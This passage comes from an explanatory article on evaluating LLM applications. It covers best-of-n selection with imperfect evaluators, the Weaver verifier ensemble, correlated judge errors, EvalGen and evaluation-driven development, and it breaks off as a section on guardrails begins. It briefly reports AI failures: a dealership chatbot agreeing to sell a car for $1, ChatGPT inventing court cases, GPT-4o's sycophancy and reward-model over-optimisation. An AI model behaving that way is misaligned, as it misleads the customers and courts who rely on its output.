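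Before training anything, the team can download an existing reward model and run it on 200 pairs that staff have already judged. If the model picks the staff's choice 70% of the time, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The team should also test an LLM judge on the same pairs. If the judge does as well and the team can afford to run it, there is little reason to maintain a reward model.

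## Picking the best of many answers with imperfect evaluators

Best-of-n selection helps only if at least one draft is good and the evaluator picks a good one. Generating more drafts makes it more likely that a good one exists, but it doesn't improve the evaluator.

### A correct answer somewhere among 10,000

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the two conditions separately in *Large Language Monkeys*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answer each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer, which they call *coverage*, was 82.9% with 100 answers per problem and 98.4% with 10,000.

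They then tried three ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one (majority voting), taking the one a reward model scored highest, and weighting each vote by its reward-model score. The largest improvement with any method between 100 and 10,000 answers was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Majority voting levels off because it can't pick out rare correct answers. If a model reaches the right answer once in 200 attempts and the same wrong answer 60 times, more attempts won't change which is more common. A better evaluator might have found the right one. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to a set of easier problems and found over 90% of it sound, so there was usually sound reasoning for an evaluator to detect. Some coverage is still probably luck, since Pythia-160M, a tiny model that got 0.27% of the harder problems right at the first attempt, reached 57% coverage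 with 10,000 attempts.

On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of real GitHub issues, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the benchmark's hidden tests identified the successful attempts, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests yet. Reaching 56% would therefore require a perfect evaluator.

### The limit set by false passes

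The refund shop's evaluator passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. With a model that is right 20% of the time, only 43% of accepted answers are correct. Drawing more answers produces more accepted ones, but the share that are correct stays at 43%. With *p*, *t* and *f* again standing for the share of correct answers, the true pass rate and the false pass rate,

chance that an accepted answer is correct = *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

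If the false pass rate falls to 1%, the limit rises from 43% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.008), or 96%. Raising the true pass rate to 100% instead would lift the limit only to 45%. Wrongly rejecting good answers mostly means having to draw more answers.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the approach to this limit. If *s* is the share of all answers that the evaluator accepts, the chance of submitting a correct answer after *n* draws is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. For the two evaluators above, that gives:

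| Answers drawn | At least one is correct | Submitted answer is correct, *f* = 30% | Submitted answer is correct, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 40% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 43% | 84% |
| 20 | 99% | 43% | 94% |
| 100 | 100% | 43% | 96% |

The calculation makes four assumptions:

- Every task is equally hard.
- Answers to the same task are independent of one another.
- The evaluator's error rates are the same for every answer.
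- The application submits a random accepted answer, or stops at the first one, and submitting nothing counts as a failure.

Real tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% on the 128 problems in Brown and colleagues' set. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but Iyengar finds only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them. On a problem that a model gets right 1% of the time, selecting with the evaluator that has a 30% false pass rate gives a correct answer at most about 3% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

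The last assumption also fails when the evaluator gives scores and the application submits the highest-scoring answer. The limit is then the share of the very top-scoring answers that are correct. It can be much higher than 43%, or lower if the evaluator gives its top scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, as an over-optimised reward model does.

### Weak tests and the cost of a bug

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested the limits of resampling with an imperfect evaluator on short Python tasks from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The evaluator was each benchmark's original tests, and the ground truth was a much more thorough set of tests. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also removed everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

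With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy equals the share of its passing solutions that are actually correct. For several weaker models, that share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling could bring them up to that accuracy.

Using samples from the same experiments, Iyengar found that HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of GPT-4o's, presumably because GPT-4o's mistakes are subtler. The weak model's passing solutions are still less likely to be correct, because it writes so many more wrong ones. At those false pass rates, if a weak model gets 10% of its solutions right and a strong one 90%, 88% of the weak model's passing solutions are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. This is another reason to measure an evaluator's error rates again whenever the model changes.

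Stroebl and colleagues also penalized wrong solutions that passed, by up to eight points. A correct solution earned one point, and finding no passing solution earned nothing. With a four-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown, even if computing cost nothing. If the penalty is large enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

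More attempts can do harm because the tasks that still lack a passing solution are mostly hard ones. The researchers' mathematical model uses figures measured for Llama 3.1 8B, whose solutions are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests pass every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. After two attempts, nearly every easy task has a passing solution, so almost all further attempts go to hard tasks. Each of those attempts has a 13% chance of passing with a correct solution and a 22% chance of passing with a wrong one. If a wrong solution that passes does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is two.

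These were small tasks with human-written tests. For some model families, including Code Llama, false passes rose more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when bugs did little harm.

### How Weaver combines 33 evaluators

Combining several evaluators can reduce false passes. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, did this with Weaver, a system built from 33 existing reward models and LLM judges. Some were far better than others, so the poor ones make a plain average less reliable. Selecting answers by the average score of ten leading reward models gave a correct answer 69.1% of the time, barely more often than the 68.4% from taking the first answer.

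A weighted average needs an estimate of how reliable each evaluator is. Researchers normally get this from a large set of labelled answers, but Weaver gets most of it from how often the evaluators agree:

1. Weaver rescales each evaluator's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. It turns the scores into pass or fail votes, with a cut-off chosen using a few labelled questions. The same questions provide an estimate of *p*, the share of answers that are correct.
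3. It drops evaluators that pass nearly everything or nearly nothing, unless the answers themselves are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.
4. It estimates the true and false pass rates of each remaining evaluator from their agreement.
5. It calculates the probability that each answer is correct, given all the votes, and picks the answer with the highest.

The fourth step assumes that two evaluators' verdicts are related only through the quality of the answer. In that case,

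share of answers that both pass = *p* × *t*₁ × *t*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ × *f*₂

Every pair of evaluators gives an equation of this kind, and Weaver searches for the rates that fit all the equations best.

Suppose half the answers are correct, and evaluators A, B and C each pass 60% of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated to quality, any two of them would both pass 36%. Suppose instead that A and B both pass 45% of answers, while A and C both pass 39%, as do B and C. These numbers fit a true pass rate of 90% and a false pass rate of 30% for A and B, and rates of 70% and 50% for C. They fit equally well with each evaluator's two rates swapped, which would make all three worse than guessing, so Weaver relies on the assumption that most evaluators are better than guessing.

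Weaver's fifth step applies Bayes' rule. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 1, since half the answers are correct. Each pass multiplies the odds by *t*/*f*, and each rejection by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *f*). If A and B pass an answer and C rejects it, the odds are 3 × 3 × 0.6, or 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If A and C pass it and B rejects it, the probability is 38%. A majority vote would treat both cases the same.

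### What Weaver gained and what it cost

Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized model, wrote 100 answers to each question in four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. These are the shares of questions for which each method picked a correct answer:

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% |
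| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver closed 78% of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. It also slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which averaged 86.7% with a single attempt. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers and the evaluators were of similar size, Weaver averaged 70.0%, while perfect selection would have reached 97.4%.

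Weaver needs fewer labels than earlier methods. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe using 5 to 10 labelled questions, about 1% of a benchmark, but their main result probably needs about 25. In one of their comparisons, the average rose from 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions to 87.5% with labels for 5%. Each labelled question also has 100 answers to mark. A program can mark them all when the correct answer is a number or a letter, but staff at the refund shop would have to read 500 replies to label five emails.

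Iyengar reanalysed data released by the Weaver team and found mixed results. On MATH500, the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time, in line with the original paper. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single LLM judge (46–49%) and far below the 72.1% originally reported. The released data cover 646 GPQA questions and come from a slightly older Llama model, which may account for some of the difference. A combined evaluator that works well in one subject may add nothing in another, so teams need to test it on their own task.

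Weaver with all its evaluators used 35.35 exaFLOPs per question, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The researchers then trained a model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's probabilities from the question and answer alone. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the computation to 1.01 exaFLOPs per question. That is a 97% reduction, but the paper also reports a reduction of 99.97%. Both figures can be right if the totals include about 1 exaFLOP for writing the answers and the 99.97% refers to checking alone. In that case, full Weaver uses about 34 times as much computation to check the answers as to write them.

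Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen (2025) say in *Weaver*, a summary of the work, that the small model fits on a laptop. But a team must first run the full set of evaluators to produce the model's training data. The researchers trained it on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so its accuracy on other kinds of question is unknown.

### Evaluators that share mistakes

Combining evaluators works best when they make different mistakes. Suppose three evaluators have the original rates, each passing 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an answer is accepted only if all three pass it. If their mistakes are independent, the combined false pass rate is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and 87% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 43% for one evaluator. If instead a fifth of the wrong answers are so plausible that every evaluator passes them, while the individual rates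 stay the same and other mistakes remain independent, the false pass rate is about 20% and only 47% of accepted answers are correct.

Real judges share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine LLM judges were wrong on 51 items, when independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

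effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation. Here it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18.

Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations above 0.94 between repeated votes by small Qwen3 models. One of them scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Models from different companies still made correlated errors when they shared a prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median score of three or four judges was not clearly better than the best single judge's score in any of the seven comparisons.

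Whether more votes help also depends on the task. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong MATH500 answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine raised false passes by 5% and true passes by only 3%, and the share of correct submissions hardly changed. On GPQA, the same change cut false passes by 25% and raised true passes by 7%, and the share of correct submissions rose by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. Extra votes raise the limit only if they raise the ratio of true to false passes.

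Shared mistakes also mislead Weaver, because it treats agreement as evidence of reliability. Suppose evaluators A and C both start to favour long answers, so that the share of answers passed by both rises from 39% to 41%, and nothing else changes. The estimated rates for A improve from 90% and 30% to 99% and 21%. Those for B worsen to 83% and 37%, although B's verdicts have not changed. Weaver's removal of near-constant evaluators does not guard against this.

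### Choosing between agents' patches

A coding agent's patch costs far more to produce than an answer to a mathematics problem, so developers choose among a few dozen at most. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had two small models write 16 patches for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project's code and wrote a rubric for the issue without seeing the benchmark's tests. GPT-5 then applied the rubric to the patches without running them. The table shows how many issues the chosen patches resolved:

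| Selection method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 as judge, no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Sonnet 4.5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubrics closed 56–63% of the gap between random and perfect selection, where "perfect" means perfect according to the benchmark's tests, which have flaws. The generated tests did worse, partly because they have to run without errors and separate good patches from bad ones. Combining the generated tests with the rubrics worked better than using either alone.

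Writing and applying a rubric cost 29 cents per issue, compared with 52 cents for the tests. Neither figure includes the cost of the 16 patches. Having Sonnet 4.5 write a patch cost 64 cents, so a team with access to this stronger model might do better to use it for the whole task.

Other 2026 results suggest that the quality of the evaluator matters more than the number of candidates. In *SWE-World* (2026), an evaluator that predicts a test report before judging a patch raised the success rate from 55.0% with one patch to 68.2% with eight. Two older evaluators reached only about 59% on patches from the same agent. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used existing evaluators to choose among 32 patches per issue, and gained 4.5% with its 32-billion-parameter model and up to 7.9% with smaller ones.

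Strong agents seem to gain less from selection. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) ranks candidates by comparing them in pairs. In one test, it raised the success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, whereas perfect selection would have reached 84.4%. The more recent *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses agents that break a task into claims, run checks on each and record the evidence. The agents can also decline to give a verdict. This method beat the previous best selection method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark for agents.

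When there is only one candidate, an evaluator can only accept or reject it. Iyengar found that filtering single patches through an LLM judge lowered an agent's success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no filter for one patch, a lenient filter for two and a stricter filter for four or more.

### Which applications can afford it

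Weaver's set-up requires up to 3,300 verdicts per question, with 33 evaluators each judging 100 answers. That makes sense only when a correct answer is worth much more than the computing and nobody is waiting for it. Repeated sampling works best for formal mathematical proofs, because a proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, however many attempts are made. It also works well for generating bug fixes overnight and checking them with thorough tests.

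Sampling can save money if it lets a team use a cheaper model. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per issue with a DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Here too, they used the benchmark's hidden tests to select among attempts, so a team without those tests would save less.

A team can decide how many answers to draw by running a small trial on a sample of tasks. The team generates perhaps 8 to 64 answers per task, labels them, and calculates how well each combination of model, number of answers and evaluator would perform. Iyengar's planning method does this, and came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight in every setting tested. Each fixed rule, such as "use the strongest model", lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Stopping at the first accepted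 answer gave about the same accuracy as drawing the full number and used 5–25% less computing.

At the refund shop, extra drafts mostly save staff time. In the 100-output example, one draft per email gave 72 good replies, 6 bad ones and 22 rejections for staff to handle. If the shop generates up to three drafts per email and sends the first that passes, it sends about 91 good replies and 8 bad ones, and staff handle only about one email. Staff handle 21 fewer emails, but between one and two more customers get a bad reply. The trade is worthwhile if a bad reply costs the shop less than about 13 times as much as having staff handle an email. The true threshold is probably lower, because emails whose first draft fails tend to be harder, and later drafts for them are more likely to be wrong.

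## Writing the evaluation before the system and the EvalGen study

Best-of-n and Weaver both need an evaluator that is ready to run. A team building a new application has to write its own, either before or after building the application. In *evaluation-driven development*, the team first writes checks that the application cannot yet pass, then changes the application until it passes them. The idea comes from test-driven development, in which programmers write a unit test before the code that has to pass it.

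### Why write the evaluation first

To write a check, a team has to decide what it wants. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *statement specification*, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a *solution specification*, which describes how to verify the result. The equation *x*³ − *x* = 0 provides both, because anyone can check an answer by substituting it back in. The question "What is the longest river in the world?" provides only a statement specification, because someone who doesn't know the answer probably can't tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong.

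The refund shop's policy is a statement specification. To turn it into test cases, staff have to settle questions that the policy leaves open, such as whether a leak reported on day 29 qualifies if nobody reads the email until day 31. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) likewise notes that engineers can read the same specification and interpret its edge cases differently until a set of tests settles the matter.

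Stoica and colleagues argue that clear specifications also help engineers find the faulty part of a system, reuse parts, and let a system act without supervision. If the shop checks the delivery-date lookup and the written reply separately, it can tell which step caused a wrong refund.

Stoica and colleagues illustrate the argument with well-known failures. A Chevrolet customer-service chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for $1, and they propose a minimum price for every offer. A lawyer submitted a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and they propose looking up every citation in a legal database. Both checks could have been written in advance, but it is much harder to know which of many possible checks to write before a failure than after it. For harmful health advice, they propose rules for what counts as "safe", which mostly restates the problem, since HealthBench needed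 hundreds of physicians to write such rules.

An early evaluation also lets a team measure each change. In *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product*, the engineer Eugene Yan recommends scoring a simple prompt as a baseline and rerunning the evaluation after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which the team defines its requirements, tests the system, sorts the failures by type, fixes them and starts again.

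Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks enough to start with, because early changes tend to have large effects. With 30 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about nine percentage points. A team would probably notice a rise from 50% to 80%, but could easily miss a rise of five points.

The third argument is that faults are cheaper to fix early. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models. One data scientist said that when problems are found late in development, colleagues respond, "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The team was then stuck with known problems that nobody would pay to fix.

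Teams may find problems early and still not act on them. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One had asked what the team would do if its product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of how well the supplied documents support the answers. The best answer was "monitor for trends". A team that writes its evaluation first can also write down which score would stop a release, before it is under pressure to meet a launch date.

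### What happened at the companies

Anthropic's guide describes several companies that benefited from evaluations, but their experiences are weak evidence for writing evaluations before the system. Anthropic developed its coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and users, and added evaluations later. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, already had many users when it started building its evaluation system, which took three months.

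Descript, which makes video-editing software, built its evaluations around three requirements: don't break things, do what the user asked, and do it well. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, report that Descript's system measures quality, cost and errors within six hours of a model change. That speed is useful, but it doesn't measure how many faults reach customers. Anthropic says that teams with evaluations can adopt a new model in days while others face weeks of testing, but it gives no data for the comparison, and Yan gives no before-and-after results.

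In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that certain results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after the researcher fixed these faults and gave it a less restrictive set-up. A product team that trusted the first score could have spent weeks improving an agent that already worked.

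An evaluation can also go out of date. The code-review company Qodo was initially unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave models one attempt at each coding task, and most of the new model's gains were on longer and more complex work.

### How EvalGen writes and selects checks

A team that wants to write checks early may not know where to begin. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help. It works on the outputs of one prompt at a time:

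1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests yes-or-no criteria. The user edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should apply each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on the outputs.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks some of the outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's marks, provided it does not reject too many good outputs.

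An output has to pass all the selected checks. EvalGen chooses which outputs the user marks by alternating between those that look most and least likely to be bad. An output looks more likely to be bad if it fails a check that nearly all the others pass, but not if it fails a check that rejects everything. In trials with 16 marked outputs, choosing them at random gave much less consistent results.

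EvalGen measures how well checks match the user's marks with a score called *alignment*. If *c* is the share of bad outputs that the checks catch and *r* is the false fail rate, then

alignment = 2 × *c* × (1 − *r*) / (*c* + (1 − *r*))

Alignment is the harmonic mean of coverage (*c*) and 1 − *r*, where *r* is the false fail rate, so it is low whenever either number is low. A check that rejects everything catches every bad output but has a false fail rate of 100%, so its alignment is 0. An ordinary average would give it 50%. The main text of the paper loosely describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false fail rate, but the appendix has the correct formula, and the published results fit it.

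### Four checks against nine

Shankar and colleagues used two tasks to compare EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses both criteria and checks automatically. In the first task, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products from product details and reviews. In the second, it extracted information from 84 medical records without including personal details. Two of the researchers marked every output to provide the ground truth.

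| | Products, EvalGen | Products, SPADE | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Bad outputs caught | 73% | 49% | 33% | 33% |
| Good outputs wrongly failed | 39% | 39% | 10% | 10% |
| Alignment | 66% | 54% | 48% | 48% |

For EvalGen's product checks, the formula gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61), or 66%.

The two sets checked for negative remarks about a product in different ways. SPADE generated a Python function that searched for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen selected an LLM judge that checked whether the whole description was positive.

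Of the 100 product descriptions, 51 were good. EvalGen's checks passed 44 descriptions, of which 31 (70%) were good. SPADE's passed 56, of which 31 (55%) were good, hardly better than the 51% without checks. Both sets of checks rejected 20 good descriptions, which may be acceptable when the model can write another for a fraction of a cent.

The medical result is more worrying. Both systems let through 18 of the 27 bad outputs, which commonly included personal information. The checks may have missed so many partly because the researchers allowed them to fail at most 10% of good outputs. For the products, they had to raise that limit to 40% before SPADE could find an acceptable set of checks.

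Human choice of criteria therefore helped on one task and reduced the number of checks by two on the other. EvalGen used 16 marked outputs per task, while SPADE used all the marked outputs. However, the comparison doesn't test whether people can choose good criteria before seeing any outputs, because the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria and two of them had marked all 184 outputs.

### Nine practitioners and a hashtag

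Shankar and colleagues then watched nine people from industry use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built applications on language models. The supplied prompt instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out and describe up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But their ratings of how well the final checks agreed with their marks ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. People gave low ratings mainly because they were still unsure of their own criteria while marking.

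People need criteria to mark outputs, but they revise those criteria as they mark, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For instance, two began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

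The prompt also told the model not to extract hashtags as entities, but participants disagreed about what that meant for "#Nike". One did not want Nike in the list at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, code that looked for the # character. The check agreed with the second participant's marks but not the first's, and marking more outputs could not have fixed this because all the candidate checks shared the same misreading. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third participant, who was also rethinking the rule.

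A team that sets all its criteria in advance will therefore probably reject some of them later. The marks it used to select its checks go out of date too. Suppose the shop's staff fail every reply without an apology, then decide that an apology is necessary only when the shop is at fault. A judge selected to match the old marks will keep rejecting good replies that don't apologize, and it will look accurate until staff mark those replies again. A new model may also make mistakes nobody has seen before, which can make the criteria drift again.

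Drift is not always an improvement, though. The two participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have realised their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit the model. Writing criteria in advance at least makes such a change visible, so the team has to justify it.

The study was also small. The participants had answered a Twitter post about validating evaluators, and most were working on somebody else's task. Staff who have handled refunds for years would probably start with more settled standards. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because those criteria depended on the outputs they saw, but the study was too short to test this. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a later scoring tool called Attune, also starts from the view that criteria should come from the data, and notes that several other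 tools still require users to state them up front.

### Standards that keep rising

There is better evidence that standards change over longer periods. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters could choose the better answer or declare both bad.

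The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose among votes from the same network address, so a change in voters does not explain it. The rise remained when Chen and colleagues adjusted for measured features of the prompts, such as language and difficulty, though they did not have the text of the prompts or answers. The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as better models appeared.

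The ranking was much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Rising standards are therefore a bigger problem for pass-or-fail evaluations than for comparisons between two outputs.

A team can measure the change by having people mark some old outputs again. Say the shop's staff passed 80% of replies in January and 78% of a new version's replies in July. If they mark the January replies again in July and pass only 70%, the new version is eight points better by the current standard. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction by estimating the monthly drift from other models' pairs and subtracting it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly corrects for drift using control ideas that people rated in both rounds of the study.

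### Reading failures before writing checks

In *Should I practice eval-driven development?* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation, answer "Generally no". Shankar also led the EvalGen study. Husain and Shankar argue that ordinary software fails in predictable ways but a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team that writes checks for imagined failures will waste effort on checks that don't matter and may get stuck deciding what to check.

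They recommend starting with *error analysis*, in which the team reads real outputs, notes what went wrong, and finds out which failures matter to its users. The team then writes evaluators only for the errors it has found that are serious enough to justify the effort. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, Husain reports spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation. Some EvalGen users also concluded during the study that they should look at outputs first. One who had chosen criteria before marking anything told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

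The two sides' advice differs less than their slogans do. Yan recommends writing evaluations before a feature, but the same essay describes a cycle that starts with looking at data and labelling failures. Anthropic recommends starting early, but with tasks taken from real failures. A team can find such failures before it has paying customers. The shop, for example, can run last year's emails through a rough prototype and read the replies before sending any.

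Practitioners' experience is also mixed. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed a software engineer who said that evaluation tools have to be in place before a team starts building features, though the engineer's own team had not yet formalised its evaluation. Another participant admitted that, before a release, "I don't know what good looks like".

### Requirements known at the start

Husain and Shankar make an exception for constraints where a team knows exactly what success looks like, such as a rule never to mention competitors. Such requirements come from the law, a company's policy or the software that will receive the output, and they stay the same whatever the model writes. A team discovers other requirements only by seeing how the model behaves. For example, it might not think to forbid asking customers for an order number they have already given until the model does so repeatedly.

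The refund shop has requirements of both kinds, and some that are partly known:

| Requirement | When the shop can settle it | Likely check |
|---|---|---|
| The refund does not exceed what the customer paid | Before building | Unit test |
| Faulty goods qualify for 30 days | Before building, once staff agree how to count the days | Old emails with staff decisions |
| The reply promises nothing beyond the policy | The rule before building, borderline phrases after reading replies | LLM judge |
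| The apology suits the complaint | After reading replies | LLM judge with examples |
| The reply does not ask for information the customer has given | After seeing the fault | LLM judge |

Guardrails that must protect the first customer have to rely mostly on requirements the team can settle before launch. Teams also need to test the requirements they know about, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in GPT-4o.

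A requirement can also seem settled when it isn't. The hashtag rule was in the prompt from the start, and two experienced people still interpreted it in incompatible ways. Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can apply this standard before building anything by having two staff members judge ten awkward cases separately. If they disagree, they need to clarify the rule before anyone writes a check for it.

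In *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, Liang (2026) recommends turning every failure that reaches users into a permanent test. The team runs the test before each later release, so it starts each new version already knowing the requirements it discovered in earlier ones.

### Do evaluation-first teams have fewer problems later?

The evidence for writing evaluations first is weak. No controlled study appears to have compared teams that do this with teams that write them later and counted the problems that follow. Liang, who favours writing tests first, leaves that comparison to future work. The proposed study would give teams the same application, time and choice of models, then test their products on cases the teams had not seen. One group would write acceptance tests first, another would adjust prompts by inspection, and a third would build the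 product and evaluate it afterwards.

Other research describes how teams work without isolating the effect of when they write their evaluations. *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* (2024) reviews existing practice and proposes a process for continuous evaluation. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) follows a university team building a teaching chatbot for 12 weeks, long enough to see its evaluation practices change, but has no second team for comparison. Company success stories are also hard to interpret, because a team with the time and discipline to write evaluations first probably does other things well too, so its products might have had fewer faults anyway.

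*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest controlled evidence, though it concerns prompts rather than teams. It tested 60 requirements on three tasks, including travel advice and product descriptions, varying which requirements the prompt stated and measuring how often outputs met each one. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. But when a newer version replaced a model, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim.

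Putting every requirement in the prompt did not solve the problem. Models met requirements 98.7% of the time on average when the prompt stated them one at a time, but GPT-4o met them only 85.0% of the time when the prompt stated 19 together. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing all the requirements but stating only those that a particular model needs. In their experiments, an automatic search for the best subset improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may follow long lists better.

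This is good evidence that a team should keep testing requirements it has never written into the prompt, but it doesn't show when to write the tests. Yang and colleagues collected their requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming about what might go wrong, and errors in the outputs of smaller models. Their list therefore included both requirements a team could write in advance and requirements it would find by reading failures.

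## Guardrails in two deployments: Air Canada's chatbot and Utah's prescribing pilot

Before release, a team can collect a few hundred outputs, have staff label them, and take its time studying the results and discussing the overall score. A guardrail checks each reply while a customer waits, without an answer key for that customer's email, and its verdict has to trigger an action immediately.

The refund shop can change a rejected reply, pass the email to staff, or have the model try again. A retry takes seconds, but a model that misread the policy once will probably misread it again. Passing the email to staff is safer if somebody is at work to receive it.

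The shop also has to decide what happens when the guardrail is too slow or breaks down. It can send replies unchecked, which removes the protection, or hold them until the guardrail recovers, which stops the service. It might hold only the replies that mention money. Even a working guardrail adds some delay, because it can't judge a whole reply until the model has finished writing it. An application that normally shows text word by word has to hold the text back until the check is done.

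### What Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt

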